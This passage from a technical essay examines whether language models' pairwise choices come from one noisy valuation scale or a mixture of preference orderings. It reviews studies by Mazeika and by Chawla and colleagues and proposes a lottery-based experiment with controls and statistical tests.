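p(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

This is a noise model, with the means as the fixed valuation.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have taken a lot of compute, so Mazeika and colleagues used a subset. They first compared each outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted the means and variances. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500, concentrating on outcomes that had similar fitted means and few comparisons so far, and refitted after each batch. They used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, to estimate 1,000 parameters.

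In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted scale predicted GPT-4o's majority choice in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. The scale fitted more capable language models better, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Preference cycles also became rarer with size, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same approach, and all 28 of its fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices.

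These figures measure only whether the scale ranks the more frequently chosen outcome higher. Suppose a chooser ranks three options in the order x, y, z in 70% of draws and z, y, x in the other 30%. The majority choices follow the ranking x, y, z, so one scale would score 100%, even though the choices come from two opposite orderings. A high score shows that a language model's majority choices mostly follow one ranking, but many mixtures of orderings also produce that pattern.

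GPT-4o also left little variation for either account to explain. Its more common answer made up 90.3% of the 20 on average. (For coin flips the average is about 59%, because 20 flips rarely split evenly.)

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the scale inside the language models. They trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate each outcome's mean and variance from a model's activations when given only that outcome. The probes did little better than chance in small models but came close to the fitted scale's accuracy in large ones, which suggests that the activations contain something like a valuation. However, a model that drew its orderings at random would still rank some outcomes higher than others on average, and a probe could learn that average.

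Some of the fitted noise comes from position bias. In close choices, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome came first. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50/50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a language model expresses indifference by always giving the same letter. Their evidence is that the scale predicts held-out choices much better after this averaging. They may be right about close pairs, but this 50/50 split doesn't come from randomness in the choices.

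### A test of one equally noisy scale

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight language models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each. The models picked the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels. The reasoning models could reason before answering, so their choices also include any variation from the reasoning trace.

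The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which any single scale must satisfy if its errors are independent and follow the same distribution. They ranked the 50 items by how often each one won on average. For any three items i, j and k in that order, they computed the shortfall

max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k),

counted it as zero if it was negative, and averaged it over all triples. For example, if i beats j 80% of the time, j beats k 70% and i beats k 75%, the shortfall is five percentage points.

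Sampling error alone produces some shortfall. To find out how much, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two items' average win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The real shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly all combinations of language model and task. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman.

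Pooling answers from several wordings could cause such failures even if a language model followed one scale within each wording. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The shortfall was still significantly larger than in the simulations, but the median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. An excess of 0.02 points is weak evidence against a single scale, because the fitted curve only approximates one and works best when the items' scores are close together.

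Fixing the order also leaves position bias in place, and position bias can break strong transitivity by itself. Suppose x, y and z have logit scores of 2, 1 and 0, and being shown first adds 1 to an option's score. If the options in each pair always follow the order z, x, y, then x beats y 88% of the time and y beats z 50% of the time, but x beats z only 73% of the time.

But a constant position bias can't explain the failures in the pooled data. Averaged over both orders, the same three rates are 69%, 69% and 84%, which satisfy strong transitivity. The two versions of the test are more convincing together than separately, because differences between wordings could explain only the pooled failures and position bias could explain only the others.

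### From one scale to several

Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models contain many people's views, which they absorb from their training text and from the annotators whose feedback shapes them. Their mixture has up to five components, each with its own Bradley–Terry scale. Every comparison begins with a random draw of a component, and the choice probability is

p(A,B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(θ_k(B) − θ_k(A)))].

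Here π_k is the chance of drawing component k, θ_k(A) is A's score in that component, and α_k is the chance of a coin flip, called a tremble. The researchers included the tremble because language models often refuse to choose in difficult moral cases and may say they are picking at random.

Despite the paper's title, each component of the mixture is a noisy scale, not a single ordering, and it behaves like an ordering only if its scores are far apart. The study therefore tests whether several noisy scales predict choices better than one, which is slightly different from testing whether the variation comes from noise or random preference.

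To count the components, the researchers used the effective number

exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k),

which gives little weight to rare components. Two equally likely components count as 2, while a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4. The table shows the averages for each language model and task. An asterisk marks fits where the estimation procedure did not converge properly.

| Language model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
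|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The results range from 1.00 to 4.89, and eight of the 28 are 1.00, meaning the mixture has only one component. These eight count against the idea that several sets of preferences explain the failures of strong transitivity. A mixture with one component is just a noisy scale with a tremble, which must satisfy strong transitivity, yet the language models violated it in all eight cases. Something else must have caused those violations. For example, OLMo 3's excess shortfall on half-lives was 7.7 percentage points, one of the five largest in the study, even though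 its mixture had only one component.

At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas and OLMo 3's 4.86 on city populations are close to the maximum of five. The true number of components could be higher, or all five components could together be approximating something that isn't a mixture.

The estimates are also least reliable when the number of components is high. Chawla and colleagues simulated choices from mixtures with one, two, three and five components and checked whether their method recovered the true values. It worked well for up to three components in most conditions. With five, it still recovered the largest component well, but it estimated the scores of the smaller ones less accurately and underestimated the coin-flip rates. It also failed when many components had similar scores or when most choices were coin flips.

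### Predicting choices the mixture hasn't seen

A mixture with five components has about 250 free parameters, while a standard Bradley–Terry scale for 50 items has 49. The mixture will therefore fit the data more closely even if the extra components only capture chance patterns. To guard against this, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups. They held out one group at a time, fitted each model to the other four, and predicted the choice rates in the held-out group.

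The mixture usually predicted the held-out rates at least as well as both the standard scale and a single scale with coin flips. The largest gains were on half-lives and moral dilemmas. Extra parameters usually make predictions of new data worse unless they capture something real, so these gains are good evidence that the choices have structure that one equally noisy scale misses.

The paper says that the mixture helps exactly where the data have several components. It attributes the small or absent gains on jokes and city populations to nearly unimodal data, in which one component has almost all the weight. But its table gives the effective number of components as 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes and 4.86 for OLMo 3 on city populations. OLMo 3's figure for jokes is 3.49, though that fit did not converge. If three components predict new choices barely better than one, they are weak evidence that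 a language model has three sets of preferences.

### Whom should the car hit?

The Moral Machine data also include people's choices, so Chawla and colleagues could fit the same mixture to both. They found three human components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. Choices in the largest component tend to spare children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. Choices in the second are roughly the opposite, sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the law.

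Gemma 4 has a single component, which resembles the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 has two main components, and neither clearly matches a human component. One of them spares pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated (correlation 0.06).

The human result shows that the method can find plausible groups in data from many choosers, and those components could be groups of people who disagree. All of Gemma 3's answers come from one language model, so its components can't be different people. They could come from the different wordings of the question, because the researchers pooled answers from all four wordings and both orders before fitting the mixture.

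This pooling affects the other tasks as well. Only two of the four wordings for jokes tell the language model that it is a comedian. If the model followed a slightly different scale for each wording, the pooled answers would be a mixture with one component per wording, even if the answers to any one wording varied only because of noise. Chawla and colleagues controlled for wording when they tested strong transitivity, but not when they counted components.

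### Could unequal noise explain the components?

Strong transitivity can fail when some options are noisier than others, as the earlier example with one very noisy option showed. Its failure therefore doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives every outcome its own variance. It is more of a problem for studies that fit the simpler version with every variance fixed at 1, such as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026).

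Unequal noise can also look like a mixture. The chooser in the earlier example ranks the options x, y, z in 70% of draws and z, y, x in the rest, so in every pair the option ranked higher in the first ordering wins 70% of the time. If a scale with equal noise for every option gives 70% for x over y and for y over z, it has to give about 85% for x over z, so a mixture predicts these choices better. But a single scale with unequal noise can come very close to them. With values of 55, 50 and 0 for x, y and z, and normal errors with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100, the rates are 69% for x over y, 69% for y over z and 71% for x over z.

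If the choices came from this single valuation, with noise that differs between items, a mixture would still predict them better than a scale with equal noise. The mixture should therefore be compared with a scale that has a separate variance for each item. Such a scale would need only 49 more parameters than the standard one, and far fewer than the mixture. Chawla and colleagues didn't fit this model. They also generated all their simulated data from the mixture, so the simulations don't show how many components the method would find in choices that came from one ranking with unequal noise.

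Majority cycles would be stronger evidence, because independent normal errors can't produce them. GPT-OSS's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman form such a cycle. But the table of results for separate wordings and orders covers only strong transitivity and a stricter rule that Bradley–Terry scales must satisfy, so it doesn't show whether majority cycles were more common than expected by chance. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles were rare in the largest language models and more frequent in weaker ones. Chawla and colleagues tested only fairly small language models, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

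### How big is Denver?

Questions with right answers also produced several components. DeepSeek-R1 needed about three for city populations, and they rank Denver, the 19th largest US city, very differently. Two components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Qwen 2.5 has a similar problem with Louisville.

It would be odd to say that DeepSeek-R1 has several sets of preferences about how many people live in Denver. Chawla and colleagues describe these components as structured confusion about particular items, but attribute the components in moral choices to different values. This distinction comes from how the researchers interpret the components after fitting the mixture, which uses the same formula for both kinds of question.

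Confusion about particular items also fits the noise model. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 has one ranking of the other 49 cities, but its estimate of Denver's population is sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. This error is independent of any errors about other cities, but a mixture needs two components to describe it. If Louisville has an independent error of the same kind, the mixture needs four components, and with a third such city it needs eight. A language model that is unsure about a handful of cities could therefore fill all five components without ever drawing a complete ordering.

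The same thing could happen with moral choices. If a language model sometimes treats an executive as an important person and sometimes as an ordinary pedestrian, the mixture may show two ethical outlooks when only the value of one character has changed. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know whether choices about many characters change together.

### Components that nobody observes

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that repeated answers from the same human annotator can reveal lasting disagreement that single answers can't. If each annotator answers once, a 50/50 split could mean that everyone is choosing at random, or that half always choose A and half always choose B. Two answers from the same annotator would differ half the time in the first case and never in the second.

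Chawla and colleagues' mixture draws a new component for every answer, so no two answers are guaranteed to share one. They therefore have to infer the components by comparing choice rates across questions, using the formula they assume.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if choices follow a mixture of two Bradley–Terry scales, the pairwise choice rates almost always determine that mixture when there are five or more options. Counting the unknowns suggests why. Five options give ten pairwise rates, and the mixture has nine unknowns: four free scores for each scale and one weight. Four options give only six rates for seven unknowns.

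The proof covers two components without coin flips, whereas Chawla and colleagues allow five components with coin flips. Their 50 items give 1,225 rates, far more than the number of unknowns, but this doesn't guarantee a unique answer. More importantly, the proof assumes that the choices come from Bradley–Terry scales. Without that assumption, many different mixtures of orderings can fit the same rates, and so can some single valuations with unequal noise.

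Chawla and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that their method can't separate multiple components from noise that is correlated across items. Suppose a language model gives more weight to obeying traffic signals in some answers than in others. The scores of everyone who crossed illegally then rise and fall together. We could describe this as one valuation with correlated errors, or as a mixture of preference orderings that give different weight to obeying the law. The two descriptions can give exactly the same choice rates.

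They also point out that nothing outside the choice data confirms the components they found, and that their account covers only how language models behave, not the mechanism. They suggest looking for matching patterns in the reasoning traces or internal activations. For example, if the traces that favor sparing the executive also favored sparing doctors and other high-status characters, the second outlook would look much more like a real set of preferences.

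## What experiment would separate the accounts in a language model?

Six pairs of lotteries and one menu of three lotteries are enough to separate the accounts in a language model that answers immediately. The researcher must also measure position bias and check that the model understands the lotteries. If the model reasons before answering, the researcher must also test whether the reasoning trace behind one choice predicts another choice.

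### The lotteries

| Label | Lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 50% chance of $100 |
| B | $40 for certain |
| C | 25% chance of $100, 50% chance of $40, 25% chance of nothing |
| D | 45% chance of $100 |
| A′ | 12.5% chance of $100 |
| B′ | 25% chance of $40 |

A dominates D, C is the even mixture of A and B, and A′ and B′ are A and B with the chances of winning divided by four. A, B and D form a closed set, meaning the researcher asks about every pair among them.

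The 45% in D comes from a pilot. The researcher offers the language model a choice between $40 and a chance of $100, and raises the chance until the model takes the gamble more than half the time. Suppose this happens at 40%. If the noise model is true and the core theory is expected utility, $40 is worth as much as a 40% chance of $100, so D lies halfway between B and A in value. The dominance pair (A and D) and an ordinary pair (D and B) then have the same value gap, whatever the language model's utility function. The pilot doesn't depend on the noise model being true. A chooser who draws r = 1 in 70% of cases and r = 0.5 in the rest would also start taking the gamble more than half the time at 40%, because the share of gambles taken would jump there from 0% to 70%.

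### What four simulated agents would choose

The first agent values each lottery at its average payoff and adds independent Gumbel errors, so the noise is logistic when it compares two lotteries. The noise is scaled so that this agent chooses A over B 70% of the time, which means each extra dollar of average payoff raises the log-odds of choosing a lottery by 0.085. The second agent makes a new draw for each question, getting r = 1 with probability 70% and r = 0.5 with probability 30%. The third does the same but with a 2% tremble. The fourth always picks the option listed first.

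The entries are percentages. In the last column, the two numbers are for when the option is listed first and when it is not.

| Menu | Option chosen | One noisy scale | 70/30 mixture | Mixture with tremble | Always first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 100 / 0 |
| A, D | A | 60.4 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 / 0 |
| D, B | D | 60.4 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 100 / 0 |
| A, C | A | 60.4 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 100 / 0 |
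| C, B | C | 60.4 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 100 / 0 |
| A′, B′ | A′ | 55.3 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 100 / 0 |
| A, B, C | A | 48.0 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 100 / 0 |
| A, B, C | B | 20.6 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 100 / 0 |
| A, B, C | C | 31.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 100 / 0 |
| Two copies of A | First copy | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 |

The noisy agent's choice probability is 60.4% for four pairs because the options in each pair differ by $5 in average payoff. The mixture's is 70% for every pair except the one in which one option dominates the other. The mixture also violates strong stochastic transitivity, since it always takes A over D but takes A over B only 70% of the time.

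The battery is less able to distinguish random preference from Blavatskyy's model of noise, because the two make much the same predictions for the dominance, mixture and scaled-down pairs. A majority cycle would be evidence against Blavatskyy's model, but a researcher can't be sure of finding one.

### Controls

The researcher should analyze the two presentation orders separately before pooling them, because pooling would make the always-first agent look like a mixture. Listing the closed set in a fixed sequence would give this agent a false ranking, so it is better to list A before D, D before B, and B before A. The agent's choices then form a cycle, and p(A,D) + p(D,B) + p(B,A) equals 3 in this layout and 0 in the reverse one. For any mixture of orderings, this sum lies between 1 and 2. It is 1.51 for the noisy scale, 2 for the mixture, and 1.99 for the mixture with the tremble.

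The researcher can measure position bias directly with menus that contain two copies of the same lottery, then check whether the bias is the same size when the options differ. If the bias varies a lot from pair to pair, subtracting a constant won't recover the preference, and the pooled results mean little.

The researcher should treat each paraphrase as a separate condition, since choices pooled across wordings can look like a mixture of preferences. Buchanan and Foster ran their tests with three wordings, and the share of consistent triples for Qwen 3 8B ranged from 90.1% to 95.7%. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, collects 4,000 comparisons per wording and fits a separate ranking to each. One of its four wordings is about which audience a film suits, and the researchers expected it to change the ranking. Including a wording like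 this tests whether the method can detect a real change in preferences.

The model must also be able to do the arithmetic. In separate conversations, the researcher can ask for the average payoff of each lottery, which of A and D is more likely to pay $100, and what C pays when it is described as a coin flip between A and B. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes a similar approach by Enke and Shubatt, who asked people which lottery had the higher expected value instead of which they preferred. Errors on such questions show how hard a comparison is. If a language model gets the average payoff of C wrong a fifth of the time, its choices between A and C will be noisy even if its preferences are stable.

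### How many answers are enough?

If a provider returns token probabilities, a researcher can read the choice probability from a single call. Wasson and colleagues did this at temperature 1, so the probabilities came from the unscaled logits. The commercial services returned only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, but the two answer labels together had at least 98% of the probability on average for every model. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities.

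Otherwise the researcher has to sample, using a fresh conversation and a new random seed each time. To distinguish two rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of answers needed for each pair is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing the rates of 0.88 and 0.73 in the earlier mixture example takes about 105 answers. The rates in the table are closer together, so distinguishing 70% from 60.4% takes about 385 answers per pair in each order. Six pairs in two orders therefore need about 4,600 answers for each wording.

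An uneven mixture would require fewer answers. If C gives A with probability 90%, the noisy agent takes A over C only 52.1% of the time, and about 115 answers are enough to distinguish this from 70%. But the two lotteries are then so similar that the model may not distinguish them. The menu of three would require even fewer answers, about 20, to separate a 31.4% share for C from 0.7%, but it is also the most exposed to the effects of adding an option to a prompt.

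The dominance pair rules out fixed noise of this size with relatively few answers, since an error rate of 39.6% is easy to distinguish from 1%. It takes far more answers to show that a low error rate stays the same as D gets closer to A. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 answers for each version of D.

### Statistical tests

For the mixture and scaled-down pairs, the researcher can compare two rates with an ordinary test of proportions, but the closed set requires other tests.

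Most tests of weak stochastic transitivity assume that it holds and look for violations, so a small or noisy data set passes easily. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses this by assuming that the rule fails. Any three options can form two possible majority cycles, one in each direction. For each cycle, the researcher takes the pairs whose observed majority goes against it and adds up

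2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))],

where x is the observed rate and n is the number of answers per pair. The test statistic is the smallest total over all cycles and all triples. A value above 4.23 is evidence for transitivity at the 5% level, however many options there are.

Suppose a model answers each pair 100 times and chooses A over D 60 times, D over B 60 times and A over B 70 times. The cycle in which A beats D, D beats B and B beats A conflicts only with the last result, for a total of 16.5. The reverse cycle conflicts with the other two results, for a total of 8.1. The statistic is the smaller total, 8.1, and the model passes. The always-first agent fails because its statistic is zero after pooling, even though a mixture fits its choices perfectly. With enough data, the noisy scale and the mixture would both pass, so the test can show that there is a ranking but not where the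 randomness comes from.

*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) provides a test of whether choices fit a mixture of orderings. Kitamura and Stoye developed it for consumer spending, but it also works for pairwise choices. The researcher lists every pattern of choices that a single ordering could produce, finds the weighted combination of patterns closest to the observed rates, and measures the distance between the two.

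If the core theory is expected utility, random preference allows only three of the 64 possible patterns of choice across the six pairs in the table (ignoring ties). With the utility of nothing set to 0 and that of $100 set to 1, only the utility of $40 can vary. If it is below 0.45, the chooser takes the first option in every pair. If it is between 0.45 and 0.5, the only change is that the chooser takes B over D. If it is above 0.5, the chooser still takes A over D but takes the second option in the other five pairs.

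The critical value has to allow for sampling error, but the usual bootstrap is unreliable when a mixture lies on the edge of what the account allows. The 70/30 mixture does, because it gives no weight to the middle pattern and predicts exactly 100% for the dominance pair. Kitamura and Stoye therefore fit a mixture that gives every pattern at least a small weight. They then simulate new samples around this fit, measure the distance for each, and reject the account if the distance in the real data is unusually large by comparison.

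The test needs a further change to allow for a tremble, because a single choice of D conflicts with all three patterns. The researcher could replace the 100% and 0% in each pattern with 99% and 1%, then check the critical value by simulation. Repeating the test without the dominance pair would also help, because most of the noisy agent's distance comes from that pair, which could hide how well the other five pairs fit.

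### When the model reasons first

To find out how much of a reasoning model's variation comes from the trace, the researcher samples several hundred traces for the same question, feeds each one back to the model, and measures q, the probability that the model then answers A.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use a version of this method called forced answer completion. They cut a trace off after each sentence, add the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and let the model finish. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed during the trace on only 32% of questions. The researcher should therefore also read the answer before any reasoning. If the model already takes A 99% of the time, the trace can explain almost no variation. Datta and colleagues also found changes of answer that soon reversed, about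 three per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so it is safer to read q at the end of the trace.

The variance of the answers, counting A as 1 and B as 0, splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = mean of q(1 − q) + variance of q,

where p is the overall rate of choosing A. The mean of q(1 − q) measures the randomness left after the trace, and the variance of q measures how much the traces differ.

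With p = 0.70, the total variance is 0.21. Suppose q is 0.97 for 70% of traces and 0.07 for the other 30%. The mean of q(1 − q) is then 0.04 and the variance of q is 0.17, so differences between traces account for 81% of the total. If q were 0.70 for every trace, differences between traces would account for none of the variance. A researcher who can't read q can sample two answers from each trace. The two answers would differ 8% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second. Both methods require inserting a trace into the model's context, so they are easiest with open-weight models.

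Differences between reasoning traces could plausibly account for a large share of the variation in choices. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) found that tokens in the reasoning trace were on average 1.15 to 1.73 times as unpredictable as tokens in the final answer, measured by negative log-probability. But a large share would not be enough to support random preference, because an early miscalculation can also produce a trace that settles the choice. A model that writes that half of $100 is $30 will confidently take the $40. Mistakes like this may show early signs. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) used changes in a model's uncertainty over the trace to predict whether its final answer to maths and logic problems would be right. Predictions from the first few hundred tokens scored 0.801, compared with at most 0.807 from the whole trace, on a scale where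 guessing scores 0.5.

The researcher must therefore use the same trace to predict a second choice. After a trace that leads the model to choose the $40, the researcher asks it about a new gamble, a 25% chance of $200. The alternative is $30 for certain in one copy of the conversation and $10 for certain in another.

| What the trace contains | 25% chance of $200, or $30 | 25% chance of $200, or $10 |
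|---|---|---|
| A cautious ordering (r = 0.5) | $30 | Gamble |
| A calculation error by a chooser with r = 1 | Gamble | Gamble |
| A decision to take sure money, which the model repeats | $30 | $10 |

Under the cautious ordering, the new gamble is worth 3.5, which is less than a sure $30 (5.5) but more than a sure $10 (3.2). A chooser with that ordering therefore takes the $30 in the first question and the gamble in the second. A chooser with r = 1 that calculates correctly values the gamble at 50 and takes it both times. The $10 question tests whether the trace has carried over a cautious attitude to risk, in which case the model takes the gamble, or only a habit of taking the sure option.

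Some errors would still look like preferences. If the trace contains a faulty method that makes every gamble look worse, the model may use the method again on the second question. To look for such errors, a researcher could use the technique in *Thought Anchors* (2025), which generates new continuations from the start of each sentence and measures how much that sentence changes the final answer. The sentence with the largest effect might be a statement about avoiding risk or a mistaken calculation. If it is a mistaken calculation, the researcher could correct it and see whether the model's caution disappears.

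### Results that would count against both accounts

Some results would fall between the columns of the table. A model might choose D over A 15% of the time and A over C 65% of the time, for example. This would count against the particular noisy scale and mixture simulated here, but a model that draws a valuation at random and then adds noise could produce it. The following patterns would be harder to explain, if they appeared within one wording and were too large for sampling error:

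- **Strong preferences that nearly vanish.** Suppose x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time, but x beats z only 60% of the time. Si shows that no mixture of noisy scales can produce this, so it would rule out each account and the two combined. The model might still have one ranking but find x and z unusually hard to compare. A weaker version of the pattern is much less informative. In an experiment on snacks that Si reanalyzes, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%, which a mixture of fixed rankings can explain.
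- **A dominated option that usually wins.** The model takes D over A more than half the time in both orders, even though it correctly says that A has the better chance of winning.
- **An option that gains from competition.** A's share rises when C joins the menu, which violates regularity.
- **A preference that reverses when the chances shrink.** If the model usually takes A over B but usually takes B′ over A′, neither account alone works with expected utility as its core theory. The same is true if C usually beats both A and B. Random preference could still survive with a different core theory.
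- **A different ranking in each order.** If the choices in each order are consistent but the two rankings disagree, and a constant position bias can't account for the difference, the model has neither one valuation nor one set of orderings that holds across both orders.
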